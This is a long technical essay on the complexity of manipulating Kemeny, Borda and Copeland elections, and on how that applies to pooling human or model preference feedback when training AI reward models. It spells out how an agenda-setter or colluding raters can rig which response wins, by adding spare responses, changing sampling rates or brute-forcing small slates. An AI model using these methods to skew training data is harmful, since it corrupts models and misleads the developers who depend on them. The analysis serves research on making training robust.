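Every majority has a margin of two votes and all the other pairs tie, so a Kemeny ranking is one that overrides as few majorities as possible. Overriding F1's win over F2 breaks every cycle that comes from F's lines, just as including F in a cover ensures that the cover touches all those lines. Since only F1 beats F2, F2 can be top of a Kemeny ranking exactly when F belongs to some smallest cover.

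A chain of four points is small enough to check by hand. F has a line to A, and A has a line to B. The spare, C, would hang off B. The chair's favourite is the candidate F2, and the chair may add C1. (C2 is already standing, but without C1 it isn't part of any cycle.)

| Slate | Fewest majorities a ranking can override | Fewest with F2 on top | Does F2 win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without C1 | 1 | 2 | No |
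| With C1 | 2 | 2 | Yes, in a tie |

Without C1 there are two cycles, and both include A1's win over A2. The best rankings override that one majority and leave F1 above F2. Adding C1 creates a third cycle, in which B1 beats B2, B2 beats C1, C1 beats C2 and C2 beats B1. Breaking all three cycles takes two overrides, and one of the best rankings overrides F1's win over F2 and B1's win over B2. A spare connected to A instead of B would not have helped, because its cycle would also have included A1's win over A2, and overriding that one majority would still have broken every cycle. With dozens of interacting spares, the chair has no obvious way to tell which ones will work together.

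The last step is to find voters who produce these majorities. David McGarvey showed in 1953 that two voters are enough for each majority. To make F1 beat F2, one voter ranks F1 first and F2 second, followed by the remaining candidates in some fixed order. The other voter ranks the remaining candidates in the reverse order, followed by F1 and then F2. The two voters agree about F1 and F2 and cancel out on every other pair. The chain has ten majorities, so it needs 20 voters. The three-bracket formula, which has only two variables, becomes an election with 38 candidates and 174 voters.

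A different construction for deleting candidates uses only four voters but more candidates. It replaces each majority, such as F2 over A1, with a new candidate who loses to F2 and beats A1.

### Choosing the raters

The proof doesn't cover adding voters under the ordinary rule because McGarvey's construction needs two voters to create each majority. A chair who picks voters individually could add one without the other. That would also shift the margins on every other pair, and the election would no longer match the graph.

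Fitzsimmons and colleagues avoided this by using a version of Kemeny's rule, described by Dwork and colleagues, that lets voters leave candidates out. A voter's disagreement on a pair counts only if the voter listed both candidates. One voter who lists only F1 and F2 can now produce one majority, so the proof works.

This version also matches AI training more closely, because a rater who compares two responses without seeing the rest of the slate casts exactly this kind of ballot. Applied to training data, the theorem concerns an agenda-setter who has a set of comparisons, a pool of further ones, and a limit on how many to include. Deciding whether some selection makes the agenda-setter's favourite a Kemeny winner is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The theorem assumes that the agenda-setter knows the result of each comparison before choosing, as a developer does when filtering a dataset after collecting it.

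The hardness of choosing voters depends on having many to choose from. Fitzsimmons and colleagues point out that with four voters there are at most 16 groups to try, so control through the voters is no harder than the winner problem. But choosing candidates can still be Σ₂ᵖ-complete with four voters, at least when some candidates are protected. If each prompt has only a few raters, the extra worst-case protection from Kemeny's rule applies to the choice of responses but hardly at all to the choice of raters.

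### Raters who collude

Manipulation can be easier for colluding raters than for an agenda-setter. If the raters want the final result to be a particular ranking $X$, their best move is to submit $X$.

The proof by Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra takes a few lines. Suppose one colluder submits some other ballot, $\mu$, and $X$ comes out as a Kemeny ranking. Now replace $\mu$ with $X$. The total number of disagreements for $X$ falls by $d(\mu,X)$, the Kendall tau distance between the two. For any rival ranking $Y$, the total falls by $d(\mu,Y) - d(X,Y)$. Distances between rankings obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from $\mu$ to $Y$ by way of $X$ is never shorter than going directly:

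$$d(\mu,Y) \le d(\mu,X) + d(X,Y)$$

The total for $Y$ therefore falls by at most $d(\mu,X)$. Since $X$ was at least as good as $Y$ before the replacement, it still is afterwards. The same argument applies to each colluder in turn.

In the nine-rater election, for example, the three raters whose honest ranking was R, Q, P made Q win by pretending to prefer Q to R. The final ranking was then Q, P, R, and they could have got the same result by submitting that ranking themselves.

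The colluders still can't easily tell whether their plan will work. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that deciding whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, as Olivier Hudry had conjectured in 2013, and Madarasi has since shown that this is true even with three voters. Deciding whether the raters can get the ranking they want is therefore as hard as any problem in coNP, although their best move is obvious. Colluders with nothing to lose can just try it, so a proof that it's hard to predict whether an attack will succeed doesn't prove that the attack is hard to carry out.

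Kemeny's rule is weaker than the Borda count in this respect. Under Borda, finding the best insincere ballots for a target ranking is NP-hard, and submitting the target ranking itself can fail. In an example from Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, five honest voters give b 13 points, a 11, c 6 and d none. A sixth voter wants the result to be a, b, c, d. If she submits that ranking, b still beats a by 15 points to 14. If she submits a, c, d, b instead, a finishes with 14 points, b with 13, c with 8 and d with 1, which is the ranking she wanted.

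Colluders who only care about which response comes top have a harder problem under Kemeny's rule. They may as well all submit the same ranking with their favourite first, but the order of the other responses can matter, and with ten responses there are 362,880 such rankings. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that deciding whether any of these rankings would make the favourite win is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They proved this only for a variant of the Slater rule, where it holds even with a single insincere voter. The Slater rule picks the ranking that overrides the fewest majorities, regardless of their size. The variant also gives candidates weights, and overriding a majority between heavier candidates counts more.

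The proof works for Slater's rule because one voter can't change the outcome of a contest that someone is already winning by two votes. It fixes nearly every contest this way and leaves a few ties for the insincere voter to break, each of which sets one variable to true or false. Kemeny's rule doesn't allow this, because every ballot changes the margin on every pair. The weights are also hard to remove from the proof. Replacing a candidate of weight ten with ten clones would let a voter scatter the clones through the ranking, which the proof has to prevent.

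### Controlling the whole ranking

An agenda-setter may want a particular final ranking rather than a particular winner, and there is no simple recipe for this like the one for colluders. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that deciding whether deleting candidates can leave the rest in a desired order is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. So unless NP equals coNP, no fast method can always find the best deletions. If one existed, the agenda-setter could run it and then check the resulting ranking. Checking a ranking is a coNP problem, so the whole task would be in coNP too.

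The paper offers only a conjecture about deleting voters. The totals in its five-voter example, discussed earlier, show why deleting the voter most opposed to the chair's target can fail. The chair wants the ranking a, c, b, which one voter shares, while three voters rank a, b, c and one ranks c, b, a.

| Voter deleted | Total disagreements for a, c, b | Total disagreements for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
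| None | 5 | 4 |
| c, b, a | 3 | 1 |
| One of the a, b, c voters | 4 | 4 |

Deleting the c, b, a voter lowers the target's total to 3, but it lowers the total for a, b, c even further. The chair is losing only on whether b or c should be higher, and the c, b, a voter agrees with the chair on that. Deleting one of the a, b, c voters leaves the two rankings tied.

Adding the voter closest to the chair's ranking can also fail. Suppose only two of the a, b, c voters and the a, c, b voter have registered, and the chair may add either another a, b, c voter or the c, b, a voter. The a, b, c voter is closer to the chair's ranking, but only the c, b, a voter produces the tie the chair needs. Removing the raters who most often disagree with a developer's preferred ordering may therefore move the result away from that ordering.

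Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, studied an attacker with a much easier goal, which is to bring the target ranking's total disagreements with the votes down to a fixed number. Fast methods exist for doing this by deleting voters, bribing them to submit a new ranking, or paying for swaps of neighbouring candidates. If every voter has the same price, the attacker deletes those furthest from the target. But a target ranking can get closer to the votes and still lose to another ranking that has got even closer, as the second row of the table shows.

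### Open cases

The main questions that Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra left open in 2021 were still open in March 2026. Jain and Thakur list three attacks of unknown difficulty on the Kemeny winner: bribing voters to change their whole ballot, paying for individual swaps, and deleting voters.

Two entries in their summary overstate what the cited work proves about target rankings. They list deleting voters to reach a target ranking as Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but cite only a conjecture. They also list bribery for a target ranking as coNP-complete, citing the observation that colluders should submit the ranking they want. That observation shows how bribed voters should vote, but not which voters to bribe, and the five-voter example suggests that this choice could be difficult. The three-voter proofs of July 2026 are about computing Kemeny rankings and winners, so they don't prove either entry.

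All the hardness also depends on P and NP being different. If they were equal, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, and every type of Kemeny control in the table would have a fast method. The question was still open in early December 2026. On the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, and tells readers who expect AI to settle it soon "don't hold your breath". Aaronson is more hopeful, and Basu and Sabin quote him as feeling for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ "is not far".

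A related question was settled in November 2026. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof, verified in Lean, that the algebraic counterparts of P and NP are different. The proof concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The result covers only methods built from those two operations, whereas P and NP allow any computation.

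A proof that P and NP differ would show that no fast method of controlling Kemeny elections always works. Theorists also believe that control is harder than the NP-complete problems, but proving this would require showing that NP and coNP differ, which is a stronger claim. If NP and coNP were equal, Σ₂ᵖ would equal NP, and rigging a Kemeny election by adding candidates would be no harder, in this classification, than rigging a plurality election the same way.

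## Which voting rules actually pool feedback in AI training?

Rigging a Kemeny election is as hard as the last section described only if someone computes the exact Kemeny ranking. Developers who pool raters' comparisons in the standard way never compute it. They train a reward model on the comparisons, and how they train it determines which response scores higher when raters disagree.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

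Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response $y$ to response $z$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$\sigma(r(y)-r(z)), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

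If raters really disagree, there may be no scores that fit every pair, and the best fit is a compromise. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem showing that, for a single prompt, the best-fitting scores rank the responses by their Borda scores. The Borda count gives a response one point each time a rater prefers it to another response on the slate. A response's Borda score therefore amounts to its average share of the vote against the other responses.

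The proof is short. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over randomly drawn responses. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives, for every response $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

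The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is the model's predicted vote share for $y$ against a random opponent, and it increases with $r(y)$. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted score. Ernst Zermelo knew the identity in 1929, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF almost a century later.

In the nine-rater election, Q beats P by 5 to 4 when they are the only responses, and the best fit puts Q 0.22 points ahead. After the agenda-setter adds R, P has 10 Borda points (6 against R and 4 against Q), R also has 10, and Q has 7. The best fit then puts P and R level, with Q 0.45 points behind. With β at 5, as in the earlier example, training multiplies the ratio of P's probability to Q's by nearly 10, whereas without R it would have multiplied the ratio of Q's probability to P's by about 3.

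The Borda score also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Suppose the developer draws the two responses for each comparison at random, discards any pair that turns out to be the same response twice, and gives some responses a better chance than others. The raters' opinions and the slate stay the same in every row of this table:

| Chance of drawing P | Chance of drawing R | Chance of drawing Q | Highest score |
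|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | P |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | R |
| 60% | 5% | 35% | Q |

An agenda-setter who knows how the raters vote on each pair can therefore make any of the three responses win without adding or removing anything. This manipulation isn't one of the standard types of control, and planning it takes only arithmetic.

Borda also lacks Kemeny's guarantee that if Q beats P and every added response, Q stays on top. Suppose a different group of nine raters ranks Q, P and an added response, S. Five rank them Q, P, S, three rank them P, S, Q, and one ranks them P, Q, S. Q beats P by 5 to 4 and S by 6 to 3, so Q is the Condorcet winner with or without S. But all nine raters prefer P to S, so adding S gives P nine points and Q only six, and P wins by 13 points to 11. This happens without a Condorcet cycle. S only has to lose more heavily to P than to Q, so a slightly worse copy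 of P is an obvious choice for someone who wants P to win.

### Taking the majority's verdict first

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair of responses before they train the reward model. The developer records which response most raters preferred and discards the size of the majority as noise. Every $P(y \succ z)$ becomes 1 or 0, so a response's average share of the vote becomes the share of opponents it beats. Ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win is Copeland's rule.

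The rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. But if a response wins every recorded contest, raising its score always improves the fit, so there is no best score. Developers have to stop training at some point or penalise large scores.

Majority labels also require several raters for each pair. If only one person judges each comparison, there is no majority to record, and training on the raw choices again produces the Borda ranking. In the nine-rater election, training on majority labels, training on raw choices and Kemeny's rule all give different results once the agenda-setter has added R.

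| How the developer pools the votes | Winner with P and Q | Winner after adding R |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Kemeny ranking | Q | P |
| Bradley–Terry on every vote (Borda) | Q | P and R tie |
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels (Copeland) | Q | All three tie |

### Reward models that can't choose every score freely

The Borda theorem assumes that training can set each response's score independently. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others, and the result can be worse than Borda. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example that needs only one rater. In a version with numbers, each response has two features, and the rater gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.

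| Response | First feature | Second feature | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The only rater ranks A first, then C, then B. Suppose training limits the overall size of the reward model's weights. The best fit then puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that clearly separates A from the other two. But C has slightly less of that feature than B, so the model ranks C last instead of B. When there are several raters, their disagreements can restrict the weights in the same way, even if the developer sets no limit.

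In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) had already studied rewards that are a weighted sum of features. They proved that a model trained with Bradley–Terry or most other convex losses can then rank one response above another even though every rater prefers the other. It can also contradict the majority preferences when these form a consistent ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can still overrule a unanimous preference. They also show that, under idealised conditions, a developer can prevent this for weighted-sum rewards by spreading the comparisons evenly across all directions in feature space. The choice of comparisons can therefore affect how the model ranks even pairs on which every rater agrees.

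### Kemeny's rule with a linear reward

In research on AI training, Ge and colleagues adapted Kemeny's rule for reward models that use a weighted sum of features. Their linear Kemeny rule chooses the weights whose ranking has the fewest disagreements with the raters. Its loss counts each disagreement as one, however large the gap in scores. That loss isn't convex, so their impossibility theorem doesn't apply.

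Linear Kemeny provably has two useful properties. If the majority preferences form a consistent ranking that some set of weights can produce, the rule returns that ranking (pairwise majority consistency). If two groups of raters each give the same ranking, pooling them gives that ranking too (separability). But unlike ordinary Kemeny, linear Kemeny fails Pareto optimality, the requirement to respect unanimous preferences.

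The counterexample has six voters and 20 responses in seven blocks. One block contains only responses 1 and 2, and all six voters prefer response 1. Each of the other blocks contains three responses, in an order that five voters support and one reverses. Given the responses' features, no set of weights can put every block in its majority order, because the first weight would have to exceed the second, the second the third, and so on to the seventh, which would have to exceed the first. At least one block must therefore be reversed. Reversing a block of three adds 12 disagreements, because it overrides a five-to-one majority on each of three pairs, while reversing the block of two adds only six. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks response 2 above response 1, even though all six voters prefer response 1.

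Restricting the possible rankings can also make the computation easier. If three responses differ on a single feature, a linear reward can produce only two of their six orders. For any fixed number of features, the number of possible rankings grows at most polynomially with the number of responses, so checking them all is efficient in theory, though impractical with thousands of features. If the features are rich enough to allow every ranking of the responses, linear Kemeny is the same as ordinary Kemeny and just as hard.

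Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule for reward learning, based on Copeland. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights can put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. The rule meets both of their main requirements and is fast to compute.

### Counting disagreements by gradient descent

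Training methods improve a model through many small adjustments, which is awkward when a loss only changes at the moment two responses swap places. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, smooth out the jump. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the response that the rater preferred, minus the score of the other. Their soft Kemeny loss for the comparison is

$$\sigma(-\Delta/\tau)$$

where $\tau$ controls the smoothing. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss approaches 0 for a pair in the rater's order and 1 for a pair in the opposite order, so the total becomes a count of disagreements. The table compares it with the Bradley–Terry loss when $\tau$ is 1.

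| Reward model's scores | Bradley–Terry loss | Soft Kemeny loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ahead by 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Preferred response behind by 2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Preferred response behind by 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

Bradley–Terry penalises a large error far more than a small one, while the soft Kemeny loss soon levels off.

An and colleagues proved that, if training finds the minimum of the soft Kemeny loss each time, the resulting ranking approaches a Kemeny ranking as $\tau$ shrinks, provided the reward model can produce one. A method that always found this minimum quickly would solve an NP-hard problem. Gradient descent follows the local slope and may stop elsewhere. The loss is also almost flat where the model is confidently wrong, so the slope there barely pushes the model towards the right order.

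The experiments used artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, each with its own free score. Soft Kemeny's rankings were much closer to the exact Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry's were. With so few alternatives, though, a computer can check every order, so a developer wouldn't need the approximation. An and colleagues also list linear Kemeny as Pareto optimal, which the six-voter counterexample contradicts.

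### A Kemeny step inside a training run

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a Kemeny objective in training a language model. The judge is another language model, trained on 40,500 human preference examples, that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two responses. The model being trained generates eight responses to each prompt, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. In the fuller version of the method, the judge compares each pair eight times and the majority verdict counts.

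The basic reward is 0.1 for each response beaten, which is Copeland's rule. When the verdicts form a cycle, the Kemeny step looks for a ranking that contradicts as few of the individual verdicts as possible, and the reward becomes 0.1 for each response ranked lower. All the votes come from one judge model answering the same questions repeatedly, so this step settles the judge's inconsistencies. Any disagreements between people went into the judge's training data before this procedure began.

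Wang and colleagues use a greedy method, published by Andrew Davenport and Jayant Kalagnanam in 2004, rather than computing the exact Kemeny ranking. The method fixes the order of the pair with the widest gap in votes, then the next widest, and so on, skipping any result that contradicts the order so far. Voting theorists know essentially the same procedure as a voting rule called ranked pairs.

The greedy method can pick a different winner from Kemeny's rule. Suppose the judge prefers A to B by 7 verdicts to 1. It prefers B to C, C to A, B to D and D to A by 6 to 2 each, and C to D by 5 to 3. The greedy method fixes A above B first, so B can't win. It then has to override one of the two 6–2 majorities involving C and one of the two involving D, which adds 4 disagreements with the verdicts each time, or 8 in total. Kemeny's rule overrides only the 7–1 majority, which adds 6, and ranks the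 responses B, C, D, A, so B wins.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on AlpacaEval2, which measures how often a judge model prefers their answers to GPT-4's. These results come from the larger of the two judges they used.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability of preferring the response (baseline) | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins against the other seven responses | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
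| The same, with eight verdicts per pair and the Kemeny step | 40.0% | 15.2 hours |
| Wins against fixed reference responses | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| The same, with eight verdicts per pair | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

Removing only the Kemeny step lowered performance by 1.9 points with the larger judge and 0.6 with the smaller one. The best result came from comparing each response with a fixed set of reference responses, without a Kemeny step. Then adding another response can't change the order of two existing ones, because each response is scored only against the references. An agenda-setter would need to influence the choice of references instead.

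Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, also have to break cycles before they fit a reward model. They would ideally drop as few majority verdicts as possible, which is close to Kemeny's objective. They point to a fast approximation that ranks responses from fewest losses to most and drops at most five times the minimum number of verdicts. Ranking by contests lost gives Copeland's order and ranking by votes lost gives Borda's, so a developer who approximates Kemeny this way ends up with a rule that reward modelling already uses.

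### Ranking models instead of responses

Some researchers use exact Kemeny rankings to evaluate models. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six older OpenAI and Anthropic models answer the same questions and rank one another's answers. By default, they merged the six rankings with Kemeny's rule. Six models can be ordered in only 720 ways, so computing the exact result is easy.

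On one test set, the merged rankings' average correlation with the rankings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers, was 0.37 for Kemeny, 0.34 for Copeland and 0.30 for Borda. On a second measure of agreement, Dodgson's rule scored 0.37 and Kemeny 0.36. Results varied so much between questions that these gaps are weak evidence for any particular rule. The merged rankings were not used in training, so rigging them would change a model's reputation but not its behaviour.

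### How a faster rule changes the attack

The winner is easy to compute under Borda, Copeland and the greedy version of Kemeny, so by Fitzsimmons and colleagues' oracle argument, the complexity of control drops to NP. In *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules*, Schlotter and Cechlárová (2025) reason the same way about choosing a slate under Copeland's rule.

The same applies to a trained reward model, if a training run counts as a fast computation. Someone with access to the pipeline can test a change to the slate by repeating the training with the same settings. This might take a lot of compute, but it avoids the inner search for a better ranking that puts exact Kemeny control in Σ₂ᵖ. The same is true of the soft Kemeny loss, because the agenda-setter only has to find out what gradient descent produces, whether or not that is the true Kemeny ranking.

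NP includes all the easy yes-or-no problems, so being in NP doesn't make a problem hard. How hard a problem is depends on the voting rule. Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024) collect the results for Borda in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2007) settled the Copeland cases in *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control*. The table compares these results with those for exact Kemeny rankings.

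| Task | Exact Kemeny | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a response wins | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | fast | fast |
| Adding a limited number of responses to make a favourite win | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Deleting responses to make a favourite win | Σ₂ᵖ-complete if some are protected | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Adding raters to make a favourite win | Σ₂ᵖ-complete if they may leave responses out | NP-complete | NP-complete |
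| Deleting raters to make a favourite win | conjectured Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Adding or deleting responses to make a rival lose | conjectured Σ₂ᵖ-complete | fast | fast |
| Adding or deleting raters to make a rival lose | conjectured Σ₂ᵖ-complete | fast | NP-complete |

### What protection is left under Borda and Copeland

Some of the remaining hardness results hold even with few raters. Zhou and colleagues report that choosing responses to make a favourite win a Borda election is NP-hard even with a constant number of votes. Schlotter and Cechlárová studied Copeland elections in which each party must nominate one of its candidates. In AI training, several models might each write two drafts, and the agenda-setter would choose one draft from each for the raters to compare. Deciding whether some choice makes a particular model's draft the only winner is NP-complete with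 just three raters. But this is slow only when there are many models, since eight models with two drafts each give only 256 possible slates.

A proof by Zhou and colleagues also suggests that limiting an agenda-setter to a few changes doesn't make control under Borda easy in general. If the agenda-setter tries every permitted set of additions, raising the limit by one multiplies the work by roughly the size of the pool, and theorists doubt that any method avoids this kind of growth. But with 20 spare responses and a limit of three, there are only 1,351 sets to check.

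*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) argues that hardness is useful when software holds hundreds of elections a minute and nobody can inspect each one for tampering. Reward modelling resembles that situation because each prompt is a separate election. The paper's Copeland results also cover voters whose own preferences form cycles, as the RRC judge's can.

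Copeland voting loses some of its protection when the number of raters is odd. In the 2007 results, controlling the outcome by adding any number of candidates is computationally hard if a tied contest gives each side half a point, but easy if it gives each side nothing or a full point. Schlotter and Cechlárová point out that an odd number of raters produces no ties, so these versions become the same rule and the easy method works for all of them.

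In that case, the agenda-setter can start by adding every spare response that the favourite beats. If an added response finishes with more wins than the favourite, the agenda-setter removes it and recounts, repeating until none does. Keeping extra spares never hurts the favourite, because it gains a full point from each and no rival can gain more. If the favourite still trails one of the original responses after this, no set of additions would have worked. A limit on additions makes the problem hard again, and the cost of raters' time may impose one. But generating responses is inexpensive, and so are extra comparisons if a model does the judging.

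The easiest attack under both rules is to put one response above another. Under Borda, each spare response changes the gap between P and Q by the number of raters who prefer P to the spare minus the number who prefer Q to it, whatever else is on the slate. In the earlier example, S was worth 9 − 6 = 3 points to P, which turned Q's one-point lead into a two-point deficit. The agenda-setter only has to calculate this difference for each spare and add the spares with the highest values. Under Copeland, the best spares to add are those that lose to P and beat Q.

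Voting theorists would class raising P above Q as blocking Q, since P may still finish behind a third response. That would be little use to P's supporters in an ordinary election, but in AI training the whole set of scores shapes the policy, so the model becomes more inclined towards P relative to Q even if neither comes first. An agenda-setter who wants only that shift can plan the attack by sorting a list.

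## Are feedback elections small enough to solve outright?

Worst-case hardness does little to protect a small election. People can read and rank only so many answers to one prompt, and slates in AI training are short. Even if a developer used the exact Kemeny rule, an agenda-setter with an ordinary computer could often try every possible attack.

### How long the slates are

In early RLHF research, raters saw very few responses at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used comparisons of four responses, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs of summaries. The summarisation researchers usually collected one judgement per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible. With two responses and one rater, any sensible rule picks the rater's choice, so there is nothing to compute.

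In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters ranked longer slates of four to nine responses per prompt, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Longer slates produced comparisons faster, since one ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers typically average all the comparisons from one prompt into a single update, so that prompts with more responses don't dominate the training. With this averaging, an agenda-setter can't give a prompt more influence just by lengthening its slate.

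Slates were still short in 2025 and 2026. Some current training algorithms generate a group of responses to each prompt and reward each response according to how it compares with the others. The RRC experiments described earlier used groups of eight, and Wang and colleagues tested groups of 16. A model judge doesn't get tired, but each verdict takes computing time. Comparing every pair eight times takes 960 verdicts for a group of 16 and 39,600 for a group of 100.

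Some feedback projects have many raters but few answers to rank. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a language model on an international opinion survey, treating each country as a separate group with a small model representing its people. Their prompts ask for a ranking of four answers. They did not use Kemeny voting to combine the groups' rewards, but a Kemeny election over four answers has only 24 possible results, however many countries vote.

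### Solving small groups first

Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 orders, which a computer can check quickly. For slightly more responses, dynamic programming avoids checking most of the orders by first finding the best order for small groups and reusing those results.

Let $D(S)$ be the fewest disagreements that any ranking of the group $S$ can have with the raters. One response has to be on top, and whichever it is, the others should be in their own best order. So

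$$D(S) = \min_{x \in S}\Big[\, D(S \setminus \{x\}) + \sum_{y \in S \setminus \{x\}} N(y,x) \Big]$$

where $N(y,x)$ again counts the raters who prefer $y$ to $x$. A group of one has no disagreements. The computer works out every group of two, then every group of three, and so on up to the full slate.

In the nine-rater election, the best order has 4 disagreements for P and Q, 3 for P and R, and 2 for Q and R. The last step tries each response on top:

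| On top | Raters contradicted by putting it there | Best order of the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 | 10 |
| R | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Q | 4 + 7 = 11 | 3 | 14 |

P wins with 10, as before. With only three responses, this method saves almost no work. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible orders but form only 1,024 groups, and there are 5,120 ways to pick a group and a response to put on top of it. Each of these choices takes at most nine additions. The usual estimate for $n$ responses, $n^2 2^n$, gives about 100,000 steps for ten responses, which more than covers this work.

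The same table gives the winner of every smaller slate, because $D(S)$ depends only on the responses in $S$. Suppose a developer generates 16 responses to a prompt and can show raters any selection of them. There are 32,768 selections that include a given favourite. A single table, which takes about 17 million steps to compute, shows whether the favourite wins each one, so the developer can choose a slate without running a separate search.

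### Trying every addition

Take a slate of seven responses, a pool of 50 spares and a limit of three additions. The number of possible additions, including adding nothing, is

$$1 + 50 + 1{,}225 + 19{,}600 = 20{,}876$$

Each election has at most ten responses. At 100,000 steps per election, the whole search takes about two billion steps, or roughly two seconds on a computer that performs a billion simple steps a second.

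Even this count includes a lot of repeated work, because many of the slates share the same groups. Each group combines some of the seven original responses with at most three spares, so there are only 128 × 20,876, or about 2.7 million, different groups. A program that stored the result for each group would finish sooner.

An agenda-setter can handle prompts one at a time, so the total computing time grows only in proportion to the number of prompts. Repeating the two-second search for all 33,000 InstructGPT prompts would take one processor about 20 hours, and several processors could share the work. Under some other rules, such as the linear Kemeny rule, the prompts can't be handled separately, because the rule has to find one set of weights that suits all of them together.

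Information may be harder to get than computing time. The search needs the majority margin for each of the 1,596 pairs among the 57 responses. With nine raters, that means 14,364 judgements about a single prompt, far more than a developer would normally collect. An agenda-setter would probably have to predict most of them with a model, and wrong predictions could lead to additions that don't work.

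### What would have to grow

The table shows how the same method copes with larger problems, at a billion steps a second.

| Responses on the slate | Spares in the pool | Most that can be added | Possible additions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 3 | 20,876 | 2 seconds |
| 7 | 500 | 3 | 21 million | 36 minutes |
| 7 | 50 | 10 | 13 billion | 16 years |
| 30 | 50 | 3 | 20,876 | 6 years |

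A bigger pool of spare responses helps the defender least. With a limit of three additions, ten times as many spares means about a thousand times as many possible sets of additions, which is still manageable. Raising the limit hinders the agenda-setter much more, because it increases both the number of slates and the size of each. A longer starting slate also defeats this method, since each extra response slightly more than doubles the work.

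The number of raters has little effect on how long an election takes to solve. The computer counts their preferences once, and after that a margin of 500 votes takes no longer to handle than a margin of five. A long slate can still be hard with only a few raters, as the hardness results for three and four raters showed.

Complexity theorists express this difference by choosing a quantity called a parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time that may grow very fast with the parameter but grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Kemeny control by adding responses is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the total number of responses, including the spares, because one table covers every slate. It can't be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of raters unless P equals NP, because that would give a fast method for three raters. Nadja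 Betzler and colleagues developed other methods that compute Kemeny rankings in time that depends mainly on the average distance between voters' rankings, so a long slate can be easy to rank if the raters largely agree.

### A general-purpose solver struggled

In the only experiment on Kemeny control in the paper that proved it Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a solver finished 114 of 215 elections, which at first seems to show that even small elections are difficult. Fitzsimmons and colleagues took the elections from PrefLib, a public collection of real preference data. Each had at least four candidates, and every voter had ranked all of them. They made the first candidate the chair's favourite, held back the last fifth of the candidates as spares, and let the chair add up to a third of the spares. They allowed one hour and 16 GB of memory per election. The solver ran out of memory on 56 elections and out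 of time on 45.

They used answer set programming, in which the user writes rules describing what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver looks for one. The solver first guesses which candidates to add and a ranking with the favourite on top. It then has to establish that no other ranking is better, which is awkward because it is designed to find things that exist. The standard workaround, called saturation, is to write the rules so that a solution exists only if every attempt to find a better ranking fails.

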